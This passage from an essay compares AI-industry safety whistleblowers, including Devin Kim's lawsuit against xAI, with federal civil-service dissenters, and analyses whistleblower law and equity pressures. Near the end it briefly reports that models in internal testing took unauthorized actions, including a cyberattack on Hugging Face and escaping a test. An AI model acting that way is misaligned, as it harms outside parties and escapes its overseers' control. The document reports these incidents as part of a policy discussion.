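The timing fits either retaliation or a genuine complaint from a colleague that happened to arrive that winter. No public evidence shows what the colleague alleged or how the company investigated the complaint. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower law, point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation and that the remaining staff will notice this.

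OpenAI shelved the product indefinitely in March, about eleven weeks after dismissing her. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), summarizing a report in the *Financial Times*, gives several reasons. In tests, the system that guessed users' ages misclassified about one in ten. Models trained on sexual material produced scenes of illegal acts that engineers struggled to filter out. The company's advisers feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and some investors saw little profit in the idea. Beiermeister's objection was one of many, so it is impossible to say how much it influenced the decision.

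### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and was promoted that December. The company dismissed him on September 15, 2025. The fullest account is Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in court in Santa Clara County, California, on June 9. Its allegations have not yet been tested in court.

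Kim alleges that in December 2024 he began complaining that the company gave safety too few resources. In January 2025 he warned that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and in July he proposed stricter tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless".

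On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed faulty code, but Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to correct the model's political leanings. He says he moved to the safety team full-time that month, found that the newest model treated some racial groups worse than others, and sent a report to the legal department in August.

By Kim's account, he briefed Musk on Friday, September 12, and planned a demonstration for the following week. On Monday evening Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, joined the meeting by phone and objected. Kim says Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba had kept changing his reason.

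xAI and SpaceX, which now owns it, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The only version of the company's reasons is therefore the one its opponent gives. No ruling on the merits had come to light by early December 2026.

Kim's lawyers make five claims. Two are for retaliation, under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of the Labor Code. The third is for dismissal in violation of public policy, the same kind of claim Gordon Tameny won the right to bring against Atlantic Richfield. The last two are for unfair competition and for breach of an implied promise of fair dealing, on the ground that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. The lawyers don't plead SB 53, which took effect three and a half months after he lost his job.

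Section 1102.5 requires Kim to connect his warnings to a violation of law. One federal statute his lawyers cite forbids giving weapon instructions to someone while knowing that the person plans a violent crime. xAI will presumably answer that it doesn't know what users intend to do with a chatbot's answers. A California provision the lawyers quote states that AI systems "should" not discriminate, which reads more like a principle than a prohibition. Their consumer-protection argument may be more promising. If xAI told customers that Grok was safe and unbiased when its own staff had found otherwise, Kim could reasonably have believed that the company was breaking an ordinary law against misleading buyers.

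He does not have to show that xAI broke any of these laws. But his first complaint, about too few resources for safety, looks like plain dissent, while in August he reported a specific defect to the lawyers. That report also came well within 90 days of his dismissal, so he can try to use the presumption of retaliation in section 98.6.

Kim also alleges that Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened. That would be a clearer violation than the others, but Kim does not claim to have reported it, and section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of foreign law.

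The case could also move from open court to arbitration if Kim signed an arbitration agreement. Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* describes a recent ruling that let eight former SpaceX employees stay in court. They say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexual social media posts, and federal law exempts sexual harassment disputes from compulsory arbitration. Kim does not allege harassment, so the ruling would not help him.

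### Would tenure or a whistleblower statute have helped?

The table imagines that each employee had tenure, or that each statute was in force when the employee objected.

| Employee | Tenure | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Probably | Only for reporting unlawful discrimination | No | Doubtful |
| Aschenbrenner | Perhaps a lighter penalty | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes, for the security memo |
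| Kokotajlo | No | No | No | No |
| Beiermeister | Yes, if her post qualified | Only for reporting a violation | No | Possibly |
| Kim | Probably | Claim pending | For the weapons warnings | Probably |

Beiermeister had the most to gain from tenure, because OpenAI would have had to prove its accusation to someone outside the company. If she had discriminated, she might still have lost her job, but the public would have better grounds for believing the accusation. However, someone of her rank might not have tenure in government, because a federal official in charge of policy could fall into Schedule Policy/Career, which provides none.

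Google's treatment of Gebru resembles the Post Office's treatment of Urban Walter, the mail clerk whose resignation it accepted although he had never offered one. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) can treat an involuntary resignation as a removal, so under civil service rules a judge would have read her email and decided whether she had resigned. If she had not, Google would have needed a charge to justify removing her. It could have cited her message to colleagues, but that would have been weak grounds for dismissal. Aschenbrenner would have had a weaker case than Gebru because he had sent a document outside the company. His best argument would have been that dismissal was too harsh a penalty for sharing a redacted document.

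Aschenbrenner's memo closely matches the reports S. 1792 would protect, because it described weak security around advanced AI and went to board members, who had the power to fix the problem. If OpenAI did tell him that the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned, he would easily pass the first step of the contributing-factor test. The company could still win by proving that it would have fired him for the leak alone. The bill would not protect the leak, because the three researchers who received it are not among the recipients the bill lists.

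Kim would probably have been a covered employee under SB 53, since he was collecting data on catastrophic risks when xAI dismissed him. His warnings about biological weapons concern a harm that could easily exceed the law's threshold, but his findings about racial bias do not. The presentation he was about to give was on bias, so xAI could argue that it dismissed him over a project SB 53 does not cover. Under S. 1792, Kim could also argue that Ba failed to respond appropriately to the weapons danger, because Ba heard specific proposals and rejected them.

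None of the four protections would have helped Kokotajlo. He had not been fired, so tenure was irrelevant. SB 53 and S. 1792 stop contracts from blocking reports to the authorities, but he wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI in public. He needed a law that stopped companies from making people stay silent to keep shares they had already earned.

### Scarce skills and rival employers

All five found other work. Gebru founded a research institute, Aschenbrenner an investment firm and Kokotajlo a forecasting group. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, lists Beiermeister as a partner. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, named Kim its president shortly before he sued.

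But none of these employers trains the most powerful models. The five could still earn a living and speak, but they lost access to unreleased systems. An analyst can avoid that loss by moving to a rival, as Jan Leike did in May 2024. He had led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned, complaining publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks.

A June 2026 ruling made it safer for rivals to hire such people, though an employee who takes files with her is still at risk. xAI had accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time, reasoning that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

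These five were also unusually prominent. An unknown junior tester, or one whose visa depends on her job, may find it much harder to get new work, but nobody has tracked such people to find out.

### What employees lose when they resign to speak

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months at the company. In a post viewed more than 115 million times, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left with no Anthropic equity because none vested until employees had stayed six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading two months after he resigned. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which presumably made the decision easier.

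Axios contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. An employee who waits for shares to vest loses less money by resigning, but if the danger is urgent, the delay may harm the public.

Shares can discourage criticism even after the employee owns them outright. In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, joined a court filing in Musk's lawsuit over the company's direction. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if the suit succeeded. OpenAI's 2024 policy change could not remove this conflict, which affects any shareholder whose warning might lower the company's value but not civil servants, who do not own shares in their agencies.

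### Publicity and colleagues' support

Press coverage led OpenAI to change its exit agreements in a week, much faster than a retaliation claim could have. It worked partly because the disputed clause was embarrassing and cost the company little money to drop. Publicity is less likely to stop the release of a model on which a company has spent billions.

Colleagues protected Gebru and Kim less well. The protest at Google did not get Gebru her job back, and Hendrycks could not save Kim's job. Kim alleges that most of xAI's safety team left after his dismissal. If so, their departure may have hurt the company, but it also removed the people most likely to object to the next release.

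OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that staff can reverse a dismissal when nearly all of them act together. The board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to profit from a planned share sale that his removal had put in doubt. Staff who defended an analyst seeking to delay a product would usually risk lowering the value of their own shares.

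Support from senior colleagues may still make an objection safer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that when Coxon went public, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), openly agreed with him. Another researcher, Marks, said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). An analyst whose research lead has publicly voiced similar concerns has less reason to fear that a general warning will end her career, but she may hesitate to object to a particular release the lead has approved.

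### Disagreement at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Departures over safety had already drawn attention in February 2026, when researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI in the same week, citing ethical concerns in OpenAI's case, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). By November the dispute was about whether models were safe enough to release, the central question of the analyst's memo. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

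OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

Two dozen sources cannot show what thousands of employees think, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The reporting does show that at-will employment has not silenced everyone at these companies, but it doesn't show whether employees speak as freely to managers, who can dismiss them, as they do to reporters.

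Some staff can now cite incidents as well as predictions. Fortune reported that models under internal testing at both companies have taken unauthorized actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. An analyst who can describe how a model escaped a test has a much stronger claim to have reported a specific danger than Vaughn Standley, the Energy Department engineer, had. She would still need to show that another escape could cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires, unless the company had also broken its published framework.

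### Costs and effects compared with federal dissent

The AI employees who objected risked losing shares that could be worth more than a civil servant earns in ten years, but they found new jobs without waiting for a judge. Babatunde Oguntade, the Veterans Affairs engineer, and Maurene Comey, the dismissed prosecutor, could make the government answer in court, but only after a long wait. Kim says he lost his equity, and he is now also at the start of a lawsuit.

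In both sectors, employers sometimes dropped a product around the time they removed the person who had criticized it. The Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew its claims tool the same month it removed Oguntade, and OpenAI shelved adult mode within a few months of dismissing Beiermeister. Neither product was central to its owner's work, and dissent had less effect where more was at stake. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after the Hitler posts, although Kim says he and others had pressed for safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency closed its research office despite the letter from its staff.

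Outsiders can also examine more of the federal dissenters' work. Anyone can read Oguntade's figures and David Graham's Vioxx study, but Kim's report on Grok went to xAI's lawyers, and Aschenbrenner's memo went to OpenAI's board. Gebru's paper is public, because she and her co-authors published it in March 2021, three months after she left Google.
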